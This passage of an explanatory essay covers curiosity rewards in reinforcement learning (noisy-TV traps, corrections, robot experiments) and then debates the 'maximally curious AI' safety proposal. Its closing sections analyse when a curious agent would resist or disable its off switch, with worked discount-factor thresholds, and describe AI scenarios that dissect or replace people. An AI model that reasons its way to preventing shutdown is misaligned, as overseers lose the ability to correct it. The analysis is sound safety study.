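Burda and colleagues described the skull behavior from watching their agents and did not measure it. They don't report how much time the agents spent near skulls, how often they died there, or whether an agent without a curiosity reward also lingered near enemies once it had no more points to collect. They could have tested whether curiosity causes the habit by comparing the agent's distance to the nearest enemy before and after its estimate of its future score fell to near zero. If curiosity is the cause, RND agents should move closer to enemies at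 that point, and agents trained on the score alone should not.

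## Agents designed to lose interest in noise

The agents at the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge and beside the television in the maze were rewarded for their whole prediction error. If an agent were instead rewarded only for the part of the error that more learning would remove, it should leave the television once its model has learned that the channels are random. Several teams have built rewards of this kind, and their results suggest that rewarding the whole error is what attracts agents to noise, and that agents can be curious without this attraction.

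### Subtracting the error that will remain

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave the forward model a second job: predicting how wrong its own guess is likely to be. They extended the tests in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. An aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) computes its reward as follows:

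1. The model reads the current observation and the action. For each number in the next observation, it outputs a best guess and a variance, the squared error it expects on average.
2. The program adds up the squared errors of the guesses.
3. It subtracts the sum of the predicted variances, and the remainder is the reward.
4. The model trains on the transition, which improves both predictions.

With μ for the guesses and vᵢ for the predicted variance of the i-th number, the reward is

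r = ‖x′ − μ‖² − η × Σ vᵢ

The weight η is normally 1. On the television with ten equally likely channels, the best guess is still 0.1 for every channel, and each press still produces a squared error of 0.9. But each of the ten numbers has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The variances add up to 0.9, which equals the squared error, so the reward for a press is zero.

The model could cancel every error by predicting enormous variances, so the training rule discourages this. For each number, training minimizes the squared error divided by the predicted variance v, plus λ × ln v. A larger v reduces the first term but increases the second. The best v is the average squared error divided by λ, so a λ of 1 should produce accurate variances and a λ of 0.1 should produce variances ten times too large.

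Mavor-Parker and colleagues first repeated Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta's experiment with handwritten digits. The reward from Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method for random transitions fell to the level of its reward for predictable ones. They then tested agents in MiniGrid mazes of four and six rooms, where an otherwise useless "television" action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. These agents also received a task reward, and the researchers counted how many different states they visited. The television greatly reduced this number for agents rewarded for raw error but hardly affected it for the AMA agents.

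The agents trained on curiosity alone in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. In some runs, they had an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. AMA agents did better than all the others when this action was available. Without it, they did worse than ICM and RND agents, probably because their model predicted raw pixels.

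The protection depended on λ, as the averages below show. The MiniGrid figures are numbers of new states, and the Mario figures are the greatest distances covered.

| Environment and λ | No television | Television |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid, 1 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid, 10 | 44 | 3 |
| Mario, 0.1 | 598 | 641 |
| Mario, 1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario, 10 | 1,092 | 451 |

In MiniGrid, the agent got stuck at the television when λ was set to the value that should give accurate variances. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the network tended not to predict uncertainty there, because MiniGrid observations contain little information, and they lowered λ to compensate. They knew the environment contained a television, but a designer who didn't know what kind of noise an agent would meet would have trouble choosing λ. The researchers suggest that future agents might estimate it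 from experience.

They also studied Bank Heist, where the noise is part of the game. They measured how much of the maze the car covered, which is better evidence of a trap than the scores mentioned earlier. The ICM agent explored at first and then began the endless entering and leaving described earlier. An agent that combined ICM's features with the AMA reward did not do this.

In the 2021 version of the experiment, the ICM agent's score rose as its coverage dropped, because new banks sometimes appeared on top of the car. The agent that avoided the trap covered more of the maze but scored poorly, so a high score in Bank Heist can mean that an agent is trapped.

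### Endless new pictures

OpenAI presented RND in 2018 as a way around the noisy-television problem, because its target network is deterministic. This should work on a television with ten channels, because the predictor soon learns all ten pictures and the reward disappears.

RND works less well if the television keeps showing new pictures. These might be drawn from the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, or they might be static, which almost never repeats, so each picture is unfamiliar and earns a reward. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the television trapped RND agents in MiniGrid, Mario and Space Invaders.

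In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) later found the same weakness in RND, which is immune to noise only if the noise doesn't reach its input. They trained two RND agents on a grid where half the cells always showed the same pattern and the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The first agent's RND networks received the pattern, and the second's received only the agent's position. By the end of training, the first agent spent 1.3 percent of its time in the predictable half, compared with 52.8 percent for the second.

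Ensemble methods train several forward models on the same data and reward the agent where their predictions differ. On the ten-channel television, all the models should eventually predict 0.1 for every channel, and the reward should vanish. Ensembles resisted the television in MiniGrid but not in the two video games, and in Mario they did considerably worse with static than with photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that these methods misestimate how much remains to be learned when a trap contains many new states. Even then, fully trained models should all predict the same average picture, so these models had probably not converged.

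### Explaining an event afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues' method, Curiosity in Hindsight, rewards an agent for outcomes that its model can't explain afterwards. They illustrate the idea with a bet on a die. Someone who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die must have landed on one to five, which made the loss certain. Someone who didn't know the rules could not explain the loss even afterwards.

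After each transition, one network reads the old observation, the action and the new observation, and produces a code. A second network tries to rebuild the new observation from the old one, the action and the code. If the agent presses the television button and channel seven comes up, the code can include the channel number. The second network can then rebuild the picture exactly, so the reward is zero.

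However, the code could also copy the new observation. The second network would then never make an error, and the agent would get no reward for exploring. To prevent this, a third network, the critic, checks whether the code is related to the old observation and the action. The channel number passes this check because nothing before the press determined it, but a code that reveals what lies behind a particular door fails, since the same door always leads to the same room. The reward is the rebuilding error plus a measure of how strongly the code depends on the old observation and the action.

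In the earlier formula, where average surprise is H + D, this method removes H without estimating it. Jarrett and colleagues proved that their reward never falls below D if its two parts are suitably weighted, and that it reaches zero once the networks have learned everything, provided the networks can represent the environment.

They tested the method by adding it to BYOL-Explore, which rewards prediction error. In the first test, agents with no task reward explored a small maze with four movable blocks. In one version, choosing to do nothing covered the next view with random pixels. BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly, and RND also did much worse than without the noise. The agent with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. It also coped with blocks that moved at random and with static that appeared by itself.

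This is the agent mentioned earlier that found most of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge despite sticky actions. With sticky actions off, it did as well as the original BYOL-Explore. The correction therefore protected the agent from noise without reducing its exploration where there was little noise to remove, at least over three training runs. The same team also reported much higher scores in Bank Heist, but those are weaker evidence because Mavor-Parker and colleagues' trapped agent had scored well in that game too.

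### Rewarding improvement instead of error

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for learning progress instead. If the error on the ten-channel television was 0.9 last week and is 0.9 today, the agent has made no progress and gets no reward, however unpredictable the next channel is. An unexplored room gives a reward only while the model is learning it. In principle, neither noise nor familiar places attract the agent for long.

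Progress is hard to measure from a single event. Suppose the model predicts 0.1 for every channel, and channel seven appears. One training step moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the picture on the screen. The squared error on that picture drops from 0.9 to 0.73, which looks like progress, but the average error on the next random channel is 0.909, slightly above the original 0.9. The model has only adjusted to the last picture, and it will do so again after every press. An agent rewarded for the drop in error on the same picture can therefore keep earning about 0.17 per press without learning anything.

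Bhaskara and Wang tested this one-step measure on their grid and compared it with a reward of their own. They train a small network, again called a critic, to predict how much error will remain at each place, and the reward is

r = current error − predicted remaining error

Rewarding raw prediction error is the special case in which the predicted remaining error is always zero, as if the agent could learn everything. In the experiment, the agents had no task reward and moved for 35,000 steps. The table gives averages over five runs.

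| Reward | Final error in the predictable half | Time spent there late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND, given the pattern | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Error minus critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error minus true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

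One-step progress did far better than raw error but worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang point out that random moves do unusually well on this grid because it has no obstacles and the agent starts beside the predictable half. The critic learns from errors measured just after the model has trained on the same pattern, so it should average out the scatter in the one-step measure but not its bias. The bias was evidently small here, since the critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5 percent of the true value by step 400. Bhaskara and Wang have tried the method only on this grid.

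*Beyond Noisy-TVs* presents Learning Progress Monitoring, a method that avoids counting the model's adjustment to the last picture as progress. A second network learns to predict the average error of the forward model's previous version in a given situation. The program compares this prediction with the current version's error on a new observation. In a three-room 3D maze, agents guided only by curiosity visited the most states with this method, both when there was a wall of static and when an action produced random photographs. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from past observations did slightly better.

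The same researchers tested several methods in MountainCar, a simple driving problem, after adding an action that replaced the observation with random numbers. The agents could also find a few task rewards. With the noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 67 percent of the possible states instead of 77, and an ensemble covered 61 percent instead of 91. With only five runs each, the gap between 67 and 61 is too small to rank the two methods under noise. AMA's coverage dropped from 33 to 13 percent, although noise had barely affected it in its inventors' own MiniGrid test. Such comparisons depend heavily on the kind of noise and on how carefully each team tunes its rivals' methods.

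Correcting for expected error can also help when nothing is random. In *Learning to See through Action*, a simulated robot arm learned to compress and rebuild camera images of itself. Large movements tend to produce large prediction errors, so the researchers rewarded the arm only for errors above the level expected for the situation and the movement. Its image model ended with 14.5 percent less error than that of an arm rewarded only for images that were hard to rebuild. Adding the uncorrected prediction error instead reduced the error by 6.8 percent.

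### What a noise-proof reward leaves in place

These remedies don't by themselves remove an agent's reason to avoid a dull reset. In the earlier example, the agent gets 1 per step at the frontier and 0.1 in the familiar opening, and it loses 57 in reward by dying. Suppose that 0.1 of the reward at every step comes from noise. Removing that noise reward completely lowers the two rewards to 0.9 and 0, but the difference between them is still 0.9, so the agent still loses 57 by dying.

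A correction that subtracts too much makes the reward negative, which can matter if returns stop at death. In the video games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2, which would lower the reward for pressing the ten-channel button from 0 to −0.9. An agent stuck among such events would gain by ending the run. Bhaskara and Wang avoid this by replacing negative rewards with zero.

None of these teams tested whether their agents avoided resets, but one result in Bank Heist fits the idea. The AMA agent that predicted raw pixels learned that the police don't chase a car that robs no banks. It could then explore undisturbed, and some episodes lasted longer than the 10 million steps of training. The agent explored well in four of its five runs and stopped exploring in the fifth. In Mario, the AMA agent also became bored despite the correction, and it got less far after its best period. Other curious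 agents also got less far when the researchers trained them for longer.

The remedies can also treat something difficult as if it were random. An AMA learns its variances from its model's errors, whatever causes them. If a shot at a wall can produce ten images and the model can't predict which will follow, the predicted variances add up to 0.9, exactly as they do for the television. The agent would then stop shooting, which would have helped in the DMLab mazes, but it would also stop before a better model could have learned how shots work. A reward for learning progress has the same weakness if the first few hundred attempts bring no improvement. In Curiosity in Hindsight, if the critic were too weak to detect that the code depends on the agent's situation, the code could contain the answer and the reward would disappear.

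Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that their critic's estimate includes errors that a better model could avoid. They consider this an advantage because it directs a limited model towards what it can learn. Whether this helps depends on what the agent ignores. To explain why noise matters outside games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe a curious warehouse robot distracted by watching another robot whose goal it doesn't understand. The other robot's movements aren't random, and a better model could predict them. A robot with their reward would learn to expect large errors whenever the other one moved, and would lose its reason to watch before its model had learned what the other robot was doing.

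## A robot arm and a humanoid trained only on prediction error

Agents rewarded only for prediction error don't always get stuck. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained two simulated robots on this reward alone, with no correction for noise, and both kept changing their behavior throughout training. One was a JACO arm with a three-fingered gripper, which had a red cube and a blue cube in a bin with sloping walls. The other was an OP3, a humanoid with 20 movable joints, on a flat plane. Each robot trained for 100,000 episodes. The arm's episodes lasted 20 seconds, for a total of about 23 days of simulated time, and the humanoid's lasted up to 10 seconds, for a total of at most 12 days.

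Neither robot used a camera. At each step, the arm's program received 72 numbers, including joint angles and the positions and speeds of the cubes, and the humanoid's program received 49 numbers about its own body. A forward model predicted the next set of numbers, and the reward was

r = tanh(10 × ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²)

Here s is the current set of numbers, a is the action, f(s, a) is the model's prediction and s′ is what happened. The function tanh is almost proportional to its input when the input is small, and it levels off at 1. A squared error of 0.01 gives a reward of 0.10, an error of 0.1 gives 0.76, and an error of 1 gives almost exactly 1. Groth and colleagues added the limit to help the policy learn, but it also keeps the reward for a wild movement from exceeding 1 per step, however badly the model predicts it.

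### What the robots did

The arm soon began pushing both cubes around, and then discovered that it could pick up a cube more easily by first pushing it up a sloping wall. At about 15,000 episodes, it developed a lasting preference for the red cube, around the time it first lifted that cube for a sustained period. By 25,000, it could lift a cube reliably without using the slopes. From about 40,000, it carried cubes out of the workspace and over long distances near the ground. At about 70,000, it balanced them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began moving both cubes at once.

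Groth and colleagues suggest that the arm kept lifting cubes because lifting added height to what the model could mispredict. This doesn't explain why the arm favored the red cube, since the cubes were the same size. It may have happened to lift the red one first, in which case it could favor the blue one in another run.

The choice of observations may also have drawn the arm to the cubes, because 48 of the 72 numbers it observed described them. A cube at rest is easy to predict, but when the arm knocks it over, its position, orientation and speed all change at once. Moving objects may also attract a robot with a camera. In an example from *Learning to See through Action*, the part of the reward based on prediction error often rose while an object was moving. *PlayPolicy* (2026), a robotics paper on learning from human play, argues that curiosity rewards don't steer robots towards the safe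 contact with objects that skilled handling requires. The JACO arm did seek contact, but nothing in its reward favoured gentle contact.

The humanoid spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. It then stumbled forwards and backwards, barely lifting its feet. After about 30,000 episodes, it began swinging its arms to take bigger steps, and at nearly 40,000 it balanced on one foot with the other leg stretched out. It also learned to catch itself when falling backwards, which led it to sit down and try various movements on the ground. At about 55,000 episodes, it went back to walking, now with quick turns and backward leaps. After about 70,000, it returned to earlier skills such as balancing, but added knee bends and stretches.

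Each timeline describes a single training run and is based on watching the robot. Groth and colleagues also saved the policy every 100 episodes, ran each saved copy 20 times, and scored it on reaching and lifting or on walking. These scores support the accounts of lifting and walking, but they don't cover balancing a cube on its edge or sitting down. The researchers say varied behaviors emerged consistently on both robots, but they don't show how much the order or timing changed from run to run.

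### Why behaviors disappear

The reward for a behavior falls as the forward model learns to predict it. Suppose pushing a cube produces a squared error of 0.05 and clumsy attempts at lifting it produce 0.03. Pushing then earns 0.46 per step and lifting earns 0.29. Once the model has trained on enough pushes to reduce their error to 0.005, pushing earns only 0.05, less than lifting. Lifting will lose its advantage in the same way, unless the arm keeps finding new ways to lift.

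The policy responds to these changes with a delay. The program scores each recorded movement when the forward model trains on it and never updates the score, so at any time the policy is learning from scores produced by about 780 successive versions of the model. An arm may therefore keep pushing cubes for a while after pushes have become predictable. When the arm changes its behavior, it can lose the old skill, because one network controls everything it does and training on a new behavior can overwrite an earlier one.

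The forward model may forget too, which could explain why the humanoid returned to balancing. Its memory held 50,000 recordings of 50 steps each, or about 12,500 full episodes, and new recordings replaced old ones at random. By 70,000 episodes, only about 9 percent of the recordings made at 40,000 would remain. A model that no longer trains on a movement may start to predict it badly again, as happened with the opening scene of Jamesbond. Groth and colleagues could have checked this by running old copies of the policy and measuring how well the current model predicted their movements. They didn't report the prediction error for each behavior over time, so this account of why behaviors come and go is inferred from how the reward works.

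A behavior can also last if the model never learns to predict it. In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated infant with two jointed arms in a room with two balls and a caregiver. When the infant pointed at a ball, the caregiver rolled it over. With raw prediction error as its only reward, the infant started this game in 64 percent of episodes and spent most of it hitting the ball back and forth between its arms. Its model still predicted these situations badly after 20 million training steps, and Doyle and colleagues conclude that they were too difficult for that kind of model. An infant rewarded for disagreement among ten models used the room much more evenly. It scored 93 out of 100 on a measure of how varied its locations were, compared with 45 for the infant rewarded for prediction error.

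The JACO arm probably moved on from pushing because its model, which received exact positions and speeds, could learn what a push would do.

The order in which the behaviors appeared is weaker evidence that curiosity caused them. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), simulated robots pursued one fixed goal, such as putting a lid on a box, with no other reward. They also learned simple skills before complex ones and did "playful" things, such as knocking a peg against a box. Some of the order in which skills appear comes from the task, because an arm can't lift a cube before it can grip it.

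### Reusing what the arm had forgotten

Groth and colleagues argue that researchers waste much of what a curious agent learns by keeping only its final policy. To test whether earlier policies were useful, they trained a new policy to lift the red cube, this time with a reward for lifting. The new policy could use five saved copies of the curious arm's policy, which stayed fixed during this training.

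The researchers picked the five copies at random from a single period, either the first, second or third 10,000 episodes. For comparison, another agent had no saved copies but received extra hand-designed rewards for reaching and moving the red cube, as steps towards lifting it. Over five runs each, copies from the second and third periods helped about as much as the hand-designed rewards.

This was a fairly easy test of reuse because some of the saved copies could already do much of the new task. The curious arm first lifted for a sustained period at about 15,000 episodes and lifted consistently between 20,000 and 35,000. A fair comparison of total effort should also include the up to 30,000 episodes spent training the copies. The researchers didn't try copies from the end of training, which would have shown how much skill the arm lost as its behavior changed. Still, the curious arm learned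 to lift without being rewarded for it, and its saved policies replaced rewards that someone would otherwise have had to design.

Someone still has to decide which copies to keep. Groth and colleagues used a test they had written to tell when the arm was lifting, but they acknowledge that writing a test in advance for every behavior isn't practical. They leave open how an agent could recognize a skill worth saving.

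### Why the humanoid learned to balance

The humanoid could earn more reward by staying upright, which is a simpler explanation for its balance than the kind of caution the Breakout agents showed. An episode ended early if the humanoid's hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright, and each step gave a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose standing almost still earns 0.05 per step, while a dramatic fall earns the maximum of 1 for eight steps. Ignoring discounting, standing for all 200 steps earns 10 and the fall earns 8, even though the fall is far more surprising.

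Groth and colleagues make the same connection, calling the avoidance of death a natural by-product of curiosity "with a positive reward". The humanoid also restarted in the same standing position every time, so the predictable reset may have contributed, but this experiment can't show that it did. The arm's episodes always lasted 20 seconds, so its behavior provides no evidence about survival.

The 15-degree limit also restricted what the humanoid could discover, because it kept the robot from falling over completely, which would have been a large source of surprise. The two-legged robot mentioned earlier had no such limit and learned to jump off a cliff edge. The OP3's progress from stumbling to agile walking may therefore be partly due to the limit and not only to curiosity.

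### Spinning and other repetitive movements

Groth and colleagues note that their arm didn't fall into "extreme behaviours like spinning motions", which they say had appeared in earlier work. They cite *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Plan2Explore, one of the agents in the Crafter comparison. Plan2Explore learns by imagining where five forward models will disagree, so its movements aren't evidence of what raw prediction error would produce. Vigorous movement can also be useful. Sekar and colleagues found that the experience their agent gathered was enough for a simulated cheetah to learn to run backwards and do flips, with no further practice in the environment.

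In *Learning to See through Action*, a robot arm rewarded for raw prediction error, with no upper limit, made larger and jerkier movements than it did with a corrected reward. The limit on the JACO arm's reward may have helped it avoid such movements, but Groth and colleagues didn't train an arm without the limit, so its effect is unknown.

A simulated fruit fly moved repetitively under many intrinsic rewards. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained the fly with each of 20 such rewards and no task. Ten times a second, it chose among seven ready-made movements, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. After training, the researchers ran each final policy for nine half-hour sessions on a rolling ball in simulated darkness. With nine of the 20 rewards, the fly made no detectable turns or turned in only one direction.

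These flies may have varied their behavior more during training. Kutscher and colleagues tested only the final policies, after learning had stopped and movements could no longer lose their reward. A saved copy of the JACO arm's policy would also tend to repeat whatever the arm was doing at that point in training.

### Robots rewarded for learning progress

Researchers had seen robots move through stages long before the JACO experiment, but with a different reward. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, warned that a robot seeking the largest prediction error might keep running into a wall because it couldn't predict how it would bounce. They rewarded learning progress instead:

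r = average error 15 trials ago − average error now

The program sorted the robot's experiences into groups and calculated progress separately for each group. Otherwise, a robot that switched from a difficult activity to an easy one would seem to have improved.

A simulated wheeled robot learned to predict its distance from a toy that responded to sounds the robot made. Some sounds made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Others made the toy stop, so the distance depended on how the robot moved its wheels, and others made it move at random. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, and later on those that made it stop. It consistently avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the distance from the stopped toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot choosing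 actions at random. A version that sought the largest prediction error spent time on sounds it could learn little from.

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a real robot dog, a Sony AIBO, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. It could turn its head, bite and swing a leg, but its program didn't specify which action suited which toy. In one run, the dog first acted at random, then only looked around. Next it bit in all directions, then swung its leg without looking at the toy. Later it looked around one of the toys, learned to bite the right one, and finally learned to hit the other.

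To find out how regular these stages were, the researchers built a simulation from recordings of the real robot and ran it 200 times. Only 34 percent of the runs followed the full pattern of looking first and then trying each action unsuccessfully before succeeding. The robot learned to bite the correct toy repeatedly in every run, and to hit the other one in 78 percent. The individual skills were more reliable than the order they appeared in. There are no such figures for the JACO arm or the humanoid.

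Prediction error and learning progress can produce similar stages as long as nothing stays unpredictable. Oudeyer describes a later humanoid that set its own goals and practiced the ones it was improving at fastest. Within a few hours, it learned to move its hand, then to push a joystick, then to steer a toy crane with the joystick, and finally to move a ball with the crane. There were also objects around it that it couldn't control, including another moving robot, and its reward gave it no reason to keep trying to control them. The JACO arm had no such distractions.

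## The proposal to make advanced AI maximally curious

When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to build artificial general intelligence "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe". Within days, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted and answered the safety argument in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Musk expected a "maximally curious" AI to favor humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality because someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and because he feared that an AI taught one set of values might flip to the opposite set.

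Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI that tries to understand the universe has to carry intelligence into the future, and that it would find a growing humanity more interesting than a planet of rocks. Patel objected that the AI might turn the same atoms into something more interesting than people. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity, and that eliminating humanity would make room for only slightly more robots, all of them alike, and would destroy the information about how people might have developed. He called the goal "the best thing I can think of" but said these were probabilities, not certainties.

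Musk still held this view in October 2026, when he spoke with the biographer Walter Isaacson. In Huxiu's Chinese translation of the conversation, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he recommends that developers build curiosity about the universe deep into an AI, along with a commitment to truth. According to the article's summary, he expects a superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. xAI's *Our Mission* gives the company's founding purpose as "to understand the universe".

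Musk usually mentions truth and curiosity together, but only curiosity gives an AI a reason to keep people around. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* points out that most people value truth because it helps them predict things and get what they want, whereas a child who loves dinosaurs cares about the facts for their own sake. An AI that valued truth only for its usefulness would need to know about people only as far as they affected its plans. Patel made the related point that some physicists did excellent science for the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, but their rigor in physics had not made them people one would want to give more power. Musk answered that they couldn't escape the systems they were in.

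### Fruit flies, happy rats and lizard-people

Alexander objects that scientific curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well" for the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Even if it wanted to see people flourish, it would eventually learn what that looks like and might lose interest. He compares this to scientists who built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and went back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

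He also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. The AI could dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest, or replace humanity with intelligent lizard-people if it found them more interesting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the same view in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the online supplement to their book on the danger of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an AI that cared about truth above all else to be lethal, because free and happy people are an inefficient means of producing truths.

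Musk's point about the robots is a partial reply. An AI with a galaxy to work with gives up very little by leaving Earth alone, since it can have its lizard-people somewhere else. But while it has only Earth, people take up a larger share of what it could use. The reply also supports keeping a sample of humanity, or a good recording, about as well as it supports leaving eight billion people free. People have put chimpanzees in reserves, but they have also put them in laboratories, often out of curiosity.

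A curious AI would compare humanity with every other use of the same resources, whereas Musk compares it with bare rock. The invented figures below measure the information an AI gains each year, with later years discounted, as in the earlier examples.

| Use of the same resources | New information per year | Total at a discount factor of 0.99 | Total at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 10, indefinitely | 1,000 | 10,000 |
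| Experiments that destroy society in 20 years | 100, for 20 years | 1,821 | 1,981 |
| Something slightly more informative than people | 11, indefinitely | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| Bare rock | 0.1, indefinitely | 10 | 100 |

People score 100 times higher than rock in both columns, consistent with Musk's argument. They score higher than the destructive experiments only if the AI is patient, and lower than the slightly more informative alternative however patient it is. His conclusion therefore holds only if the AI looks far ahead, people keep producing things it can learn from, and there is no more informative use for the resources people need.

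Alexander objects to making curiosity the whole plan for AI safety, not to including it among an AI's goals. He also doubts that anyone could give an AI that goal. Suppose trainers reward an AI for behavior that seems curious, and it searches for Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would make the world more complicated. Or it might judge how interesting something is by its complexity, and replace people with random noise.

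### What the experiments add to the argument

The experiments trained agents with a formula for curiosity as the reward. Musk's proposal is vaguer. When Patel asked how xAI would keep its model Grok truth-seeking, Musk talked about consistent axioms and testing designs against physical reality. The experiments would be relevant if developers rewarded an advanced system for novelty, or if a system came to pursue novelty for some other reason.

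The experiments best support Alexander's prediction of boredom. Prediction error, RND and learning progress all give less reward for what the agent has already learned, and the JACO arm moved on from pushing cubes once it could lift them. Musk seems to expect something similar of machines, since he told Patel that a car with too much intelligence "might get bored". People change and react to being studied, so they may stay informative for much longer than cubes do, though no experiment has measured how long.

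The experiments also show that an agent can be interested in an object without caring what happens to it. The arm's reward depended on how badly its model predicted a cube's motion, whether the arm set the cube down or dropped it. In Breakout, the agents kept the game going, most likely because restarting was boring, which resembles Musk's claim that an AI would not want a dull universe. But the game also gives some evidence against the proposal, because the agents found new patterns by knocking out the bricks.

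An agent's interests can also differ from those of the people who built it. In the DMLab mazes, agents stayed close to patterned walls instead of exploring the open corridors. Alexander imagines an AI that finds the formation of fingerprints more complex than human food culture, and grows fingers in vats. In Mario, the agent's interests matched the designers' because the designers had arranged the levels so that progress led to new scenery, but no one has arranged the world so that a machine will find human welfare more novel than anything else.

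Alexander's example of noise is weaker, because several later ways of rewarding curiosity largely keep agents from being drawn to it. The agents that fired at walls probably had models too simple to predict the result, and a far more capable system might not have that problem. Still, he suspects that for most formal definitions of curiosity, something dull would satisfy the definition better than people do, and the DMLab agent's switch from shots to walls is consistent with that.

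### From a reset to a shutdown

Alexander adds that developers can tell an obedient AI to be curious, and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. If they make it maximally curious from the beginning, they lose that option. Musk thinks it "foolish to assume" that people could control something vastly more intelligent, so he has little reason to value that option. Anyone who does want to keep an off switch needs to know whether a curious AI would let people use it.

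The Atari agents avoided dying, but it takes several steps to get from there to shutdown, and one of them fails.

1. Agents without an end-of-episode signal kept their games going, probably because a reset returned them to scenes they already knew.
2. A reset is followed by more reward. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that expects a return of 100 loses 57 of it by dying.
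3. No reward follows a permanent shutdown, so the same agent would lose all 100. At a discount factor of 0.999, a reset costs 86 and a shutdown costs 1,000.
4. The agent can learn the cost of a reset, because it has been through thousands of them. It has no experience of a final ending. When researchers switch the program off for good, the agent receives no further observation, so its estimates never adjust to what happened.

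The inference fails at the fourth step. The game agents learned to avoid a setback inside the game, but nothing in their training could have taught them to avoid the end of training. An agent whose returns stop at death learns to treat some endings as final, as the humanoid did when it learned to balance. But it learns this only about events it can observe, such as tilting too far, not about a researcher's decision to stop the run.

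Martin, Everitt and Hutter found a mathematical version of the same gap in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They studied AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable world it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They defined death as receiving no more observations. AIXI never observes its own death, so each step it survives counts as evidence that it is safe. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it actually takes falls towards zero, whatever the true chance is. It can still believe that an action it has never taken would kill it.

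An agent that plans doesn't need to have experienced a shutdown, any more than people need to have died in order to fear death. It could work out from its model of the world that a shutdown would end its learning. It would then have a reason to prevent one, under these conditions:

- Its model includes the shutdown and connects it with something the agent can influence.
- It chooses actions for the rewards it expects later, including rewards from after the time of the shutdown.
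- It expects those rewards to be positive on balance.
- Preventing the shutdown costs it less than it expects to gain.
- It has no stronger reason to accept the shutdown, such as another goal that its developers trained into it.

The more patient an agent is, the smaller the chance of shutdown that makes disabling its off switch worthwhile. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and may be shut down in 20 steps. It could spend those 20 steps disabling the switch, with no reward during that time. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is worthwhile if the chance of a shutdown is above 22 percent. At 0.999, which makes the agent more patient, the threshold falls to 2 percent. This is a problem for Musk's argument, because the patience that gives an AI a reason to preserve people also gives it a reason to keep them away from the switch.

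Whether rewards are positive matters just as much. Martin and colleagues proved that if rewards are never negative and the agent knows how its world works, it avoids an action that would certainly kill it, provided another action has some value. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death as soon as an action can bring it about. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to cause this switch. Squared prediction error is never negative, so an agent that planned for it would have a reason to stay on. If developers also subtracted reward for the energy and computing the agent used, its net reward could drop below zero once it had little left to learn, and it would then do better by letting people switch it off.

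### Agents that want only to know

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau worked out an ideal version of a maximally curious agent more than ten years before xAI existed. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that gets no outside reward and aims to explore its world completely. Orseau proved that its behavior becomes optimal for this goal, for certain ways of weighting the future. In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he said the idea is attractive because an agent can fake a reward by tampering with whatever delivers it, but it can't fake knowledge, since it already knows anything it would plant for itself to find.

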